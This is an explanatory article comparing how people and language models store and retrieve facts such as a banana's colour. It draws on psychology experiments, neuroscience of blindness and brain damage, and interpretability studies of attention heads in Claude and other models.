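# Do language models answer from the same kind of knowledge as people, and how can the comparison be tested?

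## What it means for an answer to come from stored knowledge

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and predict how it continues. They give the same answers as people to many simple questions. For example, both answer "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is. Psychologists explain the person's answer by semantic memory, which is general knowledge of facts and concepts, as opposed to memory of particular events. A natural explanation for the model's answer is that the model also has some record of what bananas are like and draws on it.

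Such a record is a stored representation, a lasting internal state that carries a piece of information and that a person or model can use to answer questions about it. People who explain the answer this way usually also assume, often without noticing, that the same stored representation of a fact is used to answer every question about that fact. Under this single-store assumption, "What colour is a banana?", "Is a banana red?" and "Name a yellow fruit" all draw on the same record.

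The single-store assumption is true of a well-designed database. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, call this property "task-invariance" and point out that AI researchers often treat a model's parameters as a knowledge base, which would have this property. The everyday idea of a belief includes a similar assumption. The philosopher Stephen Stich says that the common-sense view treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states" with a causal role. On this view, each belief is a separate item that has a meaning and helps to produce other thoughts. In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that certain neural-network models of human memory are incompatible with that view. If those models are right about people, the single-store assumption may fail for people too.

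### Three senses of "the same knowledge"

Saying that a person and a model have the same knowledge about bananas can mean three things. It can mean that both have the same information (content), that each uses one representation to answer many questions (organisation), or that both go through the same steps from question to answer (process). Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a machine holds a stack of cards, one for every question anyone might ask about bananas. The card for "What colour is a banana?" has "yellow" on it, and the card for "Is a banana red?" has "no". A person could hold the same information in a single record and answer each question by recalling what bananas are like. The machine instead finds the matching card, which it can use for only that question.

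Two people can organise their knowledge in the same way but differ in what they believe and how they answer. Suppose each has one record for bananas and uses it for everything. One believes that bananas are yellow and answers by picturing the fruit. The other has only ever seen a red variety, believes that all bananas are red, and answers by recalling a sentence from a schoolbook. Two systems can also match only in process. Suppose both check "Is a banana yellow?" by retrieving a colour and comparing it with the one in the question, but one retrieves "yellow" from an all-purpose record and the other retrieves "green" from an entry used only for yes-or-no questions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) expected to see this retrieve-and-compare process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* reports no clear evidence of it.

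Real models, like imaginary ones, can organise the same content in different ways. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a worst case in which a model learns the same structure separately in different contexts, such as different languages, and shares no representations between them. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that, for most of the facts examined, at least two different sets of a model's layers were each enough to retrieve the fact.

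A model that organises or processes information differently from people does not necessarily lack knowledge. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians who talk and act just as people do but have very different underlying psychological mechanisms. He writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny on that ground that they are intelligent. The same reasoning applies to knowledge, so a model could know what colour bananas are in a way unfamiliar to us.

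### What the single-store assumption predicts

If a single record supplies the answers, they should agree across wordings and formats. One qualification is necessary, because a system can fail at a format for reasons that have nothing to do with the fact. A child who knows the colour of bananas may not know how to fill in a multiple-choice sheet. Elhelo and colleagues build this qualification into a precise version of the prediction, which they apply to successive snapshots of a model from the course of its training. Write E(f, t) for the first snapshot at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t. Write E(f, other) for the first at which it retrieves f in any other format, and E(t) for the first at which it is competent at format t in general, which they take to mean that it retrieves at least a quarter of the test facts that way. A single store then implies:

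E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other), E(t) )

Suppose a model first completes "Bananas are" correctly at snapshot 30 and becomes competent at multiple choice at snapshot 50. If both formats draw on one record, the model should get the multiple-choice question about bananas right by snapshot 50. If it doesn't, the formats probably don't share a record. A correct answer is much weaker evidence that they do, since the model could have learned the two answers separately by then.

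The assumption also predicts that a change to the store will change every answer that depends on it. If a researcher replaces "yellow" with "blue" in the banana record, the answer to "Is a banana yellow?" should become "no", and bananas should disappear from lists of yellow fruit. No part of the system should affect the answer to the banana question in only one format. Spare copies complicate this test, because removing one of two interchangeable records changes no answers, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the missing record had held nothing.

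Finally, a fact learned once should be usable in any direction. A system that has learned that bananas are yellow should be able to give the colour when asked about the fruit, give the fruit when asked about the colour, and combine the fact with others to work out that a banana and a lemon have the same colour. This is the weakest of the predictions as a test of storage, because a failure in one direction may lie in retrieval. For example, a printed telephone directory has one entry per subscriber, but it is impractical for finding a name from a number because the entries are sorted by name.

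How a model learned a fact also affects what it can do with it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, question–answer pairs and implications of the fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence could recall the fact and recognise paraphrases of it, but they did much worse on questions that required them to apply it, combine it with another fact, or reason about what would follow if things were different. More repetition, up to 192 training steps, brought no consistent improvement on those questions, while the more varied training narrowed the gap to 3–4 points. The scoring was strict, and the weaker models often gave approximately correct answers. Even so, repetition seems to produce something closer to a memorised sentence than to knowledge the model can use in many ways.

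### How a language model turns a question into an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits a text, such as "The colour of a banana is", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this list as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

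The vectors pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Each layer computes an update from the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

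Because layers add to the stream, whatever one layer contributes stays available to all later ones unless some layer cancels it.

The attention update comes from attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The model has to predict the next word at the position of "is", where the vector at the start carries nothing about fruit. The information that the sentence concerns a banana sits one position earlier. An attention head gives a score to every position up to the current one and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It then adds a blend of information from those positions, in those proportions, to the current vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, with the labels for layer and head left out, the output at position i is

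Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to i

where x(j) is the vector at position j, a(i, j) is that position's share, and W is a table of numbers that determines what the head copies. So where a head copies from and what it copies are separate matters.

The feed-forward update works on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential interpretation of this update as a kind of memory, in which some of the numbers detect patterns in the vector and others supply the content to add when a pattern is present. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, here most likely "yellow", adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

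A model's weights, which include W above, are the numbers fixed by training. They hold whatever the model has learned, and they are the same whether the text is about bananas or tax law. Activations, which include everything in the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes from its weights while it processes a particular text. If a stored representation has to last, then a model's stored representation of bananas must be in the weights. A pattern of activations that goes with "yellow" shows that the model has retrieved the colour, but not how the weights store it.

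*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) plots retrieval in progress in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers. The model received questions about people, towns and films, each with a country as its answer, and the plots show its internal state for each question at six layers. At layer 1, all the questions lay in one cloud. At layer 14, the questions for a few countries, such as India, stood apart from the rest, and at layer 15 most of the questions had separated according to the country the model went on to name.

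### What counts as evidence

Answers alone can't show where they came from. For example, two devices might multiply whole numbers from 1 to 99 in different ways. One is a lookup table with 9,801 entries, which finds the entry for 7 × 8 and prints 56. The other is a calculator that follows a procedure Block describes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. It starts from zero, then repeatedly adds 7 and takes one off the 8 until the 8 has become zero. Both devices give the same answer to every question in their range, so no list of questions and answers can tell them apart. But corrupting the table's entry for 7 × 8 makes only that answer wrong, and 8 × 7 still comes out as 56, whereas damaging the calculator's adding mechanism makes nearly every answer wrong.

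In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* Block extends the idea from sums to conversation. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing, and replies by finding one that begins with what the user has typed so far. It would converse as well as a person but have, Block writes, "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that internal processes matter to intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects that conclusion and appeals instead to the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour. Their dispute is about what intelligence is, but the example is persuasive on the narrower question of storage, because the machine could talk about bananas in many conversations without any record that two of them share.

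Asking the model how it arrived at an answer does not help either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, rather than recalling the sum from a memorised table or using the method children learn at school. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

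Cognitive scientists have long worked with this limitation. Many follow the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about language models and linguistics, reports that several commentators warn against drawing conclusions about the steps or the machinery from a match with human behaviour on the problem by itself. Behavioural evidence can still narrow the possibilities, especially when a system makes mistakes. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, whereas a device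 that simply counted would do equally well on both. The difference is presumably because the number 30 is more common in text.

Correlational evidence comes from examining a model's activations while it works. Researchers look for features, which are directions in the activations that they associate with a concept such as "yellow". They also train probes, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from the activations. If a probe can recover the colour of a banana, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. The clouds of questions in Llama are evidence of this kind.

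To find out what an answer depends on, a researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing the model's activations or weights to see which answers change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They found features for Texas in its activations, suppressed them, and switched on features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good causal evidence that an intermediate step about the state contributes to the answer, although they also found a shortcut operating alongside it. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

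The Dallas experiment changed activations during a single question, so it is evidence about how the model produces an answer. To test the single-store assumption, researchers would need to change the information about bananas stored in the weights, then ask the question in every format to see which answers change together.

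## How people know that bananas are yellow

Psychologists have studied how people check simple facts since the late 1960s. In a typical experiment, someone reads a sentence such as "A robin is a bird" and presses one button for true or another for false. This task is called verification, because the person judges a stated answer rather than producing one. Almost everyone gets the easy sentences right, so researchers measure how long each decision takes, assuming that extra steps take extra time.

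### Looking facts up and working them out

In 1969 Collins and Quillian proposed that semantic memory is a network of linked concepts. "Robin" is linked to "bird", and "bird" is linked to "animal". To check "A robin is a bird", a person searches for a path between the two concepts and finds a single link. "A robin is an animal" should take longer to check, because the person has to follow two links and make an inference. Every theory of memory needs some inferences like this. Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978) point out in *Issues in Semantic Memory* that people can confirm that Julius Caesar was a living thing without having stored that fact, because they know that he was a person and that people are alive.

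The original network could not explain why people are quicker to confirm that something belongs to a category when it is a typical member. Someone who finds apples more typical than strawberries should be quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit, yet both are one link away from "fruit". In 1974 Smith, Shoben and Rips explained this with a model that replaced the links with features. In their feature comparison model, a person who reads "A robin is a bird" first compares all the features of robins with all the features of birds, essential or not. If the overall similarity is very high, as it is for robins, the person answers "true" at once. If it is very low, as in "A pencil is a bird", the person answers "false". Penguins and bats fall in between, so the person moves to a slower second stage and checks only the features that define a bird, such as having feathers. When the researchers fitted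 the model to reaction times, they estimated that the second stage took 280 milliseconds for small categories such as birds and fruit, and 161 milliseconds for animals and plants, larger categories that they expected to have fewer defining features.

The two models differ on what is stored in memory. In the network model, "A robin is a bird" is a stored fact. In the feature comparison model it isn't stored, and a person works it out each time from what robins and birds are like. This still requires some facts to be in memory, presumably including the colour of a banana.

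Glass and Holyoak returned to the network in 1975 and added a way to reject false statements. In their marker search model, links have labels, and two kinds of thing cannot overlap if their links to the same category have the same label. "Robin" and "chicken" have links to "bird" with the same label, so a person who follows both links finds that no robin is a chicken. Glass, Holyoak and Kiger (1979) noted that much of the evidence about how people make these decisions comes from false sentences, for which the two newer models make opposite predictions.

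### How people reject false statements

If people compare features, they should take longer to reject a false statement when the two things in it are more alike. If they search for a contradiction, they should be quickest when one comes to mind easily. To find out which contradictions come to mind easily, Holyoak and Glass (1975), in *The Role of Contradictions and Counterexamples in the Rejection of False Sentences*, asked 32 students to complete sentences such as "All fruits are ..." so that they were false. Almost any noun would do, but many students wrote the same few words, nearly all of them related in meaning to the subject. The researchers then timed 14 students as they judged whether sentences were true or false. These are the average results for some of the statements beginning with "all":

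| Kind of statement | Example | Time (milliseconds) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, common completion | All doctors are people | 1,364 | 7.2% |
| True, rare completion | All doctors are graduates | 1,454 | 10.4% |
| False, common completion | All fruits are vegetables | 1,346 | 3.3% |
| False, rare completion | All fruits are flowers | 1,492 | 13.9% |
| False, unrelated | All fruits are hills | 1,315 | 1.1% |

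The students rejected common falsehoods about 150 milliseconds faster than rare ones, even though raters had judged the common pairs to be more closely related, which is the opposite of what the feature comparison model predicts. The students also rejected unrelated statements quickly, even though few people had thought of completions such as "hills", which is a problem for the marker search model. Shoben and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 20 students and found the same order, with unrelated statements clearly rejected the fastest.

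Both sides then adjusted their models. Holyoak and Glass suggested that very general differences, such as the one between living and non-living things, come to mind quickly, an explanation they called "admittedly ad hoc". Shoben and colleagues asked 29 students to rate how easily one thing could become the other, and these ratings matched the order of the reaction times. But they chose this rating after seeing the times, so the match only weakly supports their model. A simpler reading is that people can reject a statement in at least two ways, by noticing that two things are unrelated or by finding a specific contradiction.

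People reject some false statements by another method, which is to think of a counterexample. Canaries are birds, so to reject "All birds are canaries" a person has to think of a different bird, such as a robin. Holyoak and Glass found that students rejected such statements about 109 milliseconds faster when there was an obvious counterexample. Shoben and colleagues objected that two of the sentences were in the wrong group, and that without them the difference fell to 76 milliseconds and was no longer statistically significant. Holyoak and Glass got a clearer result in a further experiment, where students rejected statements like "All buildings have elevators" 180 milliseconds faster than statements like "All buildings have windows", for which counterexamples are harder to think of. Students got 43% of the harder statements wrong, and realised straight afterwards that they did know a counterexample.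 People can therefore answer a question wrongly despite knowing the fact that settles it, because they don't retrieve that fact in time.

People also have more than one way to accept a true statement. In the same experiment, students took about as long to confirm "All knives have blades" as "Some knives have blades", which suggests that they retrieved the fact. For statements such as "All knives have handles", the word "all" added 297 milliseconds. Many students said they had thought of several examples and agreed because they found no exception. Others used more general reasoning, such as that oceans are huge and islands are common, so all oceans probably have islands.

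People sometimes accept and reject statements by the same process, but not always. Holyoak and Glass argue that the information that confirms "Many arrows are sharp" also contradicts "Many arrows are dull". Similarly, a person who retrieves "yellow" can use it both to accept "Bananas are yellow" and to reject "Bananas are red". Kamath and colleagues expected to find this retrieve-and-compare process in Claude. But a person could also reject "Bananas are hills" without thinking of any particular fact about bananas.

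Holyoak and Glass conclude that all these methods draw on one body of knowledge, but their reaction times can't establish that, because separate stores of knowledge could produce the same delays. Better evidence about how the knowledge is stored comes from people who learned about colour in different ways, and from people who have lost part of what they knew.

### What blind people know about colour

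Sighted people can learn that bananas are yellow by looking at them or from what other people say. People born blind can learn about colour only from language and inference, but they still learn a great deal. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. Blind children start to use colour words at about the same age as sighted children, and they understand that objects can have colours but events cannot. Blind people know that orange is more like yellow than like green. In one experiment, all but a few blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately.

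However, the participants in that experiment did not use colour when they sorted fruit and vegetables into groups. Blind and sighted people also differ in how they group animals by colour, size and shape. It seems that someone can correctly answer "What colour is a banana?" even if colour has little influence on how they think about bananas in other tasks.

In their own experiment, Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people to rate how strongly people experience the things named by 100 words, including "banana", through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating for vision was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, which was not a statistically significant difference. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch. The question was about people in general, so the blind participants could answer it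 from what they had learned about sighted people. In their review *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, Bedny and Saxe (2012) argue that blindness greatly changes how the brain handles sensory information but leaves concepts largely unchanged.

In 2020 researchers used brain imaging to compare sighted people with people who had been blind from birth or early life. They found that some brain regions support colour knowledge only in the sighted, while one region, the upper part of the front of the left temporal lobe, supports it in both groups. They concluded that the brain has at least two forms of knowledge about objects, one from the senses and another from language and reasoning, and that sighted people have both.

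Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, had already found that this part of the brain is important for ideas that a person cannot perceive. They scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people as they listened to words. In the blind group, the region responded more to words such as "red" and "rainbow" than to words such as "square" and "rain", which name things that blind people can perceive by touch or hearing. The sighted group showed no such difference. In both groups, the region also overlaps with areas that respond more to abstract words such as "freedom" than to words for everyday objects. For someone born blind, "red" may therefore be partly like an abstract idea.

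### When brain damage affects colour knowledge

If sighted people have two forms of colour knowledge, brain damage might affect one and spare the other. *Neural subsystems for object knowledge* (Hart and Gordon, 1992) describes a patient, K.R., who seems to be such a case. She could not name animals by sight or sound, although she could name other living things and objects. She was also very poor at describing what animals look like, and had difficulty with questions such as "What colour is an elephant?" Yet she could tell correctly coloured pictures of animals from incorrectly coloured ones. Her knowledge of other properties of animals was intact.

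Hart and Gordon conclude that healthy people have two separate representations of properties such as an animal's colour, one based on vision and the other on language. K.R. had lost access to the second. Her case shows a dissociation, in which one ability is lost or changed while a related one is spared. Her two tasks differed in the response they required as well as the form of knowledge, since she had to produce an answer in one and judge a picture in the other. But she could still describe other properties of animals, which a general difficulty in producing words would not explain.

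Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with...*, tested whether the two forms depend on each other. They studied 33 stroke patients and 35 healthy people of similar age and education. They chose patients without major damage to the visual regions on the underside of the brain that respond to colour. In a scanner, participants saw pictures of 16 common fruits and vegetables and pressed a button to indicate whether each one's skin is normally red. The pictures were greyscale, so participants had to remember the colour.

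The researchers then measured how much colour information the visual regions contained. For each pair of items, they compared the similarity in brain activity with the person's rating of how similar the two colours were. A region contains information about remembered colour if two red fruits produce similar activity in it and a red and a green fruit produce different activity. The researchers controlled statistically for similarities in shape, general appearance and meaning. They also estimated how intact the connections between visual and language regions were, using a scan that measures how water moves along nerve fibres.

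One particularly important connection joins the visual regions to a language region at the front of the left temporal lobe, in the same general area that supports colour knowledge in blind people. The more intact this connection was, the more colour information the patient's visual regions contained. After the researchers controlled for the total amount of stroke damage, the correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the matching connection on the right side of the brain was −0.01.

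Outside the scanner, the patients took two tests of colour knowledge with 30 fruits and vegetables. In one, they judged whether a spoken colour word matched the item in a greyscale picture. In the other, they judged whether a picture showed an item in its usual colour. Patients with a more intact connection had higher combined scores (correlation 0.46). The amount of colour information in the visual regions did not predict the scores (correlation 0.11, which could easily be due to chance). The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this second result because they had deliberately chosen patients whose visual regions were largely undamaged.

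The word "requires" in the title overstates this evidence. The patients answered the question about red skin correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the healthy participants. Patients with a more intact connection were also better at recognising objects in general. When Liu and colleagues controlled for that, the correlation between how intact the connection was and the colour scores fell to 0.32, just short of statistical significance. Their results still make it unlikely that a person's visual regions work entirely independently of the language system.

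Monkeys can store the colours of objects without language. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain despite the absence...*, scanned three macaques as they looked at greyscale pictures of foods they knew, including bananas, strawberries and kiwis. The researchers had trained a computer program to recognise the same animals' brain activity when they saw red, green and yellow stripes. Applied to activity from the greyscale pictures, the program identified the food's usual colour more often than chance in six of the seven colour-sensitive regions examined. It had been trained only on stripes, so it could not have relied on the shapes of the foods.

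In another experiment, the monkeys saw foods in correct and incorrect colours, such as red strawberries and green ones. Activity in two of the colour-sensitive regions distinguished the correct pictures from the incorrect ones. The monkeys only had to look at the pictures in the scanner, so these results, like those from a probe, do not show that they used the information.

The macaque results are compatible with those from the stroke patients. Visual regions may be able to store colours on their own but come to depend on language regions in people who have used both since childhood. Alternatively, the damaged connection may carry information that has little to do with language.

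### One hub or two representations

Some researchers explain cases like K.R.'s without a second representation. In the hub-and-spokes account, a central hub represents concepts in a form not tied to any one sense, and "spokes" connect it to brain regions for perception. Chiou and Rich (2014), in *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia*, apply this account to people who experience colours when they see or think of letters. They suggest that the hub links the letter to its colour, while experiencing the colour may require the spokes. They compare this with ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that a banana is yellow.

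When shown a picture, K.R. could access her knowledge of an elephant's colour, but she could not put that colour into words, although she could still describe other properties of animals. Two separate representations explain this more easily than a single hub, provided that the language system also keeps the appearance of animals apart from their other properties, as Hart and Gordon propose. A single hub with one record of the colour could also explain it, but only if the damage was specific enough to stop her describing the colour and not those other properties.

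Evidence from semantic dementia, a disease that mainly damages the front of the temporal lobes, fits the hub account better. Liu and colleagues describe earlier research in which patients with it had severe difficulty with the colours of objects, even in tests that used only pictures. Their visual regions were relatively well preserved, so if those regions held a complete and independent record of colour, the patients should have passed the picture tests, as K.R. did. However, the disease causes widespread damage and can disturb regions far from where it is most severe, so it may have affected two representations at once.

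Both accounts may be partly right. According to Liu and colleagues, the lower, inner part of the front of the temporal lobe is more involved in combining information from different senses, and the upper, outer part is more involved in knowledge that comes from language. A person could therefore have a hub and a separate language-based representation in neighbouring parts of the same lobe. Even if there is only one record of a banana's colour, the hub account requires several routes to and from it. Damage to one route could leave a person able to tell that a banana is the wrong colour but unable to say what colour it should be.

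## How Claude checks whether a banana is yellow or red

In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, judges a statement about the colour of a banana. The model answered "Yes" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red".

The researchers expected the model to retrieve a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question. If it did, its activations should include a step that combines "colour" and "banana" to get "yellow", even when the question mentions only red. To their surprise, they found no clear evidence of this step. Instead, they found some attention heads that respond when the stated colour suits a banana, which they call concordance heads, and others that respond when it doesn't, which they call discordance heads.

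### Following the answer back to its sources

The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. Each active feature is a point in the graph, and the number on each line between two features shows how much one contributed to the other. To read the graph, a researcher starts at the answer and follows the strongest lines backwards.

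Earlier attribution graphs could show that information had moved from one word to another, but not why, because they took as given which positions each attention head copies from. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Its graph connected the letter B in the list of options to the answer "B", but left out how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by splitting each head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

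Tracing the answer "Yes" backwards led to features for correct answers, and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing the answer "No" led to features for false statements about equalities, and then to a feature for discordant statements. Each of these features was active for only one of the two questions.

Both trails then led to the word "banana", where the active features represented bananas or nouns in general. These features varied a little between the two questions, but the variation didn't explain why one led to "Yes" and the other to "No". The important difference was that concordance heads carried the information forward for the "yellow" question, while discordance heads carried it for the "red" one.

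### How an attention head can test a match

To score an earlier position, an attention head uses two lists of numbers. It computes one list, the query, from the vector at the current position i, and another, the key, from the vector at the earlier position j. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j)

The head gets its queries and keys by multiplying the vectors by tables of weights. If M is the table that combines these two steps, the score depends directly on the vectors x(i) and x(j):

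score(i, j) = x(i) · M · x(j)

Researchers can describe each vector approximately as a sum of features, each with its own strength. The score then expands in the same way as (a + b)(c + d) expands into ac + ad + bc + bd, with one term for every pair of features:

score(i, j) = Σ s(f) · t(g) · m(f, g) + remainder

Here s(f) is the strength of feature f at the current position, t(g) is the strength of feature g at the earlier one, and m(f, g) is a number, fixed by the head's weights, that measures how much the pair raises or lowers the score. The remainder covers constant terms and anything in the vectors that the features don't capture. Researchers can sort the terms by size to see which pairs of features matter most.

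An invented example shows how a head can use this to test a match. Suppose the current word is "yellow", where a feature for yellow has strength 2, and the earlier word is "banana", where a feature for bananas has strength 1. In a concordance head, m(yellow, banana) is +1, so the pair contributes 2 × 1 × 1 = +2 to the score. In a discordance head, m(yellow, banana) is −1, so the pair contributes −2. Suppose also that no other pair matters and that there is one rival position, with a score of 0. A head turns scores into shares by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the shares for "banana" are:

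- concordance head: e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88
- discordance head: e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1) ≈ 0.12

If the word in the question is "red" instead, and m(red, banana) is −1 in the concordance head and +1 in the discordance head, the two shares swap values.

Kamath and colleagues found that, in Claude, the combination of yellow and banana raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while the combination of red and banana did the reverse. Concordance heads also turn what they copy from "banana" into the feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads turn it into the feature for discordant statements. Claude can therefore check the stated colour without a separate step in which it names the correct one.

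### Changing the colour inside the model

To test this explanation, the researchers altered what the concordance and discordance heads received from the word "yellow" in the question. They turned down one feature for yellow and turned up one for red. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more. Even a moderate change was enough to switch the answer from "Yes" to "No".

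This is good evidence that the heads help determine the answer. It also counts against a strong role for the process the researchers had expected. They changed only the input to these heads, so any other part of the model comparing the stated colour with a retrieved one would still have received "yellow" and should have favoured "Yes". The answer changed anyway, so any such process was too weak to prevent it.

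Amplifying the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also change the answer, and combining several heads had a stronger effect. This does not mean that the model normally relies on one head, since amplification makes a head's contribution larger than usual. Switching a single head off might have no effect. In another experiment in the paper, where Claude had to repeat a name from earlier in the text, the researchers intervened on about 3–10% of the heads. They suspect they needed so many because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop working.

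Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more force than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. As one possible explanation, Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model answers "Yes" only if the statement passes every check. A discordance head may instead give strong evidence that the statement can't be true. They compare this to the way a person can tell that 24 × 4 = 1023331 is false without working out the product, because the number is far too big, or because it is odd when the product must be even. Alternatively, because the two tests used different heads, the discordance heads may just have more influence on the output.

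### Checking a sum without working it out

The same heads seem to check simple arithmetic. Claude answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the researchers replaced the 5 with a 6. At the position of "23", they found features for numbers spaced 5 apart, such as 13, 18, 23. Together with a "5" earlier in the sum, these features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. With a "6", they did the reverse. Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model worked out the correct total first. It seems to detect that 18 and 23 are 5 apart, and to check whether the number added is 5.

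If the heads can check both colours and sums, they probably detect agreement in general. The researchers also found evidence for this in the heads' weights. The eigenvalues of each head's table M, numbers that summarise how the table transforms vectors, tended to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. Roughly, a concordance head gives a high score when two positions contain similar information, and a discordance head does so when they conflict.

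Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found related heads in four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights each. The models read short solutions to problems, such as one in which Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, so that 5 + 8 = 13 and Jane has 13 apples. They then judged whether the reasoning was valid. The researchers used eight templates for the problems and put a wrong number in the sum, the conclusion or both. A model passed only if it rejected the solution with the error and accepted the matching solution without it. These were the average pass rates:

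| Model | Error in sum only | Error in conclusion only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models could complete each of these sums correctly, but they often accepted solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples", where the sum and the conclusion give the same wrong answer.

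Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers, whose attention is stronger when the digits of the sum match those of the conclusion. An error repeated in both places passes this check because the digits still match. To confirm that these heads matter, the researchers gave them the attention patterns from solutions with an error only in the sum, amplified about threefold. The models then caught many more of the repeated errors, with at most six heads changed in each model.

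The researchers also looked for the point at which each model works out the correct total. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, probes could read the total only from the higher layers, after the consistency check. Copying activations from layer 22 into layer 1 improved the model's accuracy on repeated errors by around 81%. A similar change improved Llama less. These results suggest that the models miss the error partly because they compute the correct total too late. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because probes could also read the total with moderate accuracy from the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini and the mathematical version of Qwen, which were the best and worst of the four at catching repeated errors.

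Kamath and colleagues see their findings as further evidence that models have distinct mechanisms for checking answers and for computing them. A consistency head compares two numbers in the text, which requires no knowledge of arithmetic. Claude can't check the colour of a banana this way, because the question mentions only one colour. The other colour has to come from what Claude learned in training.

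The separation may also vary between models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies components that a model uses in three judging tasks, then measures how much the model uses them to check factual claims. Google's Gemma-3-12B relied on them far more than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did. A finding about how one model checks facts may therefore not apply to another.

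### The model or a stand-in

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objects that methods of this kind study a stand-in for a model rather than the model itself. This is a serious problem for the original attribution graphs. To make them, Ameisen and colleagues trained more interpretable features to imitate a model's feed-forward updates, then replaced those updates with the features' output. Their best stand-in for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as that model only 50% of the time, in tests that excluded the model's most confident predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still reports about 50% agreement.

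Researchers can correct the stand-in so that its output on any single prompt matches the original's exactly, but its steps may still differ. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore proposes that a change to the stand-in should have the same effect as that change in the original. Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test. One layer after a change, its effects in the two models were similar, scoring about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The discrepancies grew with each further layer.

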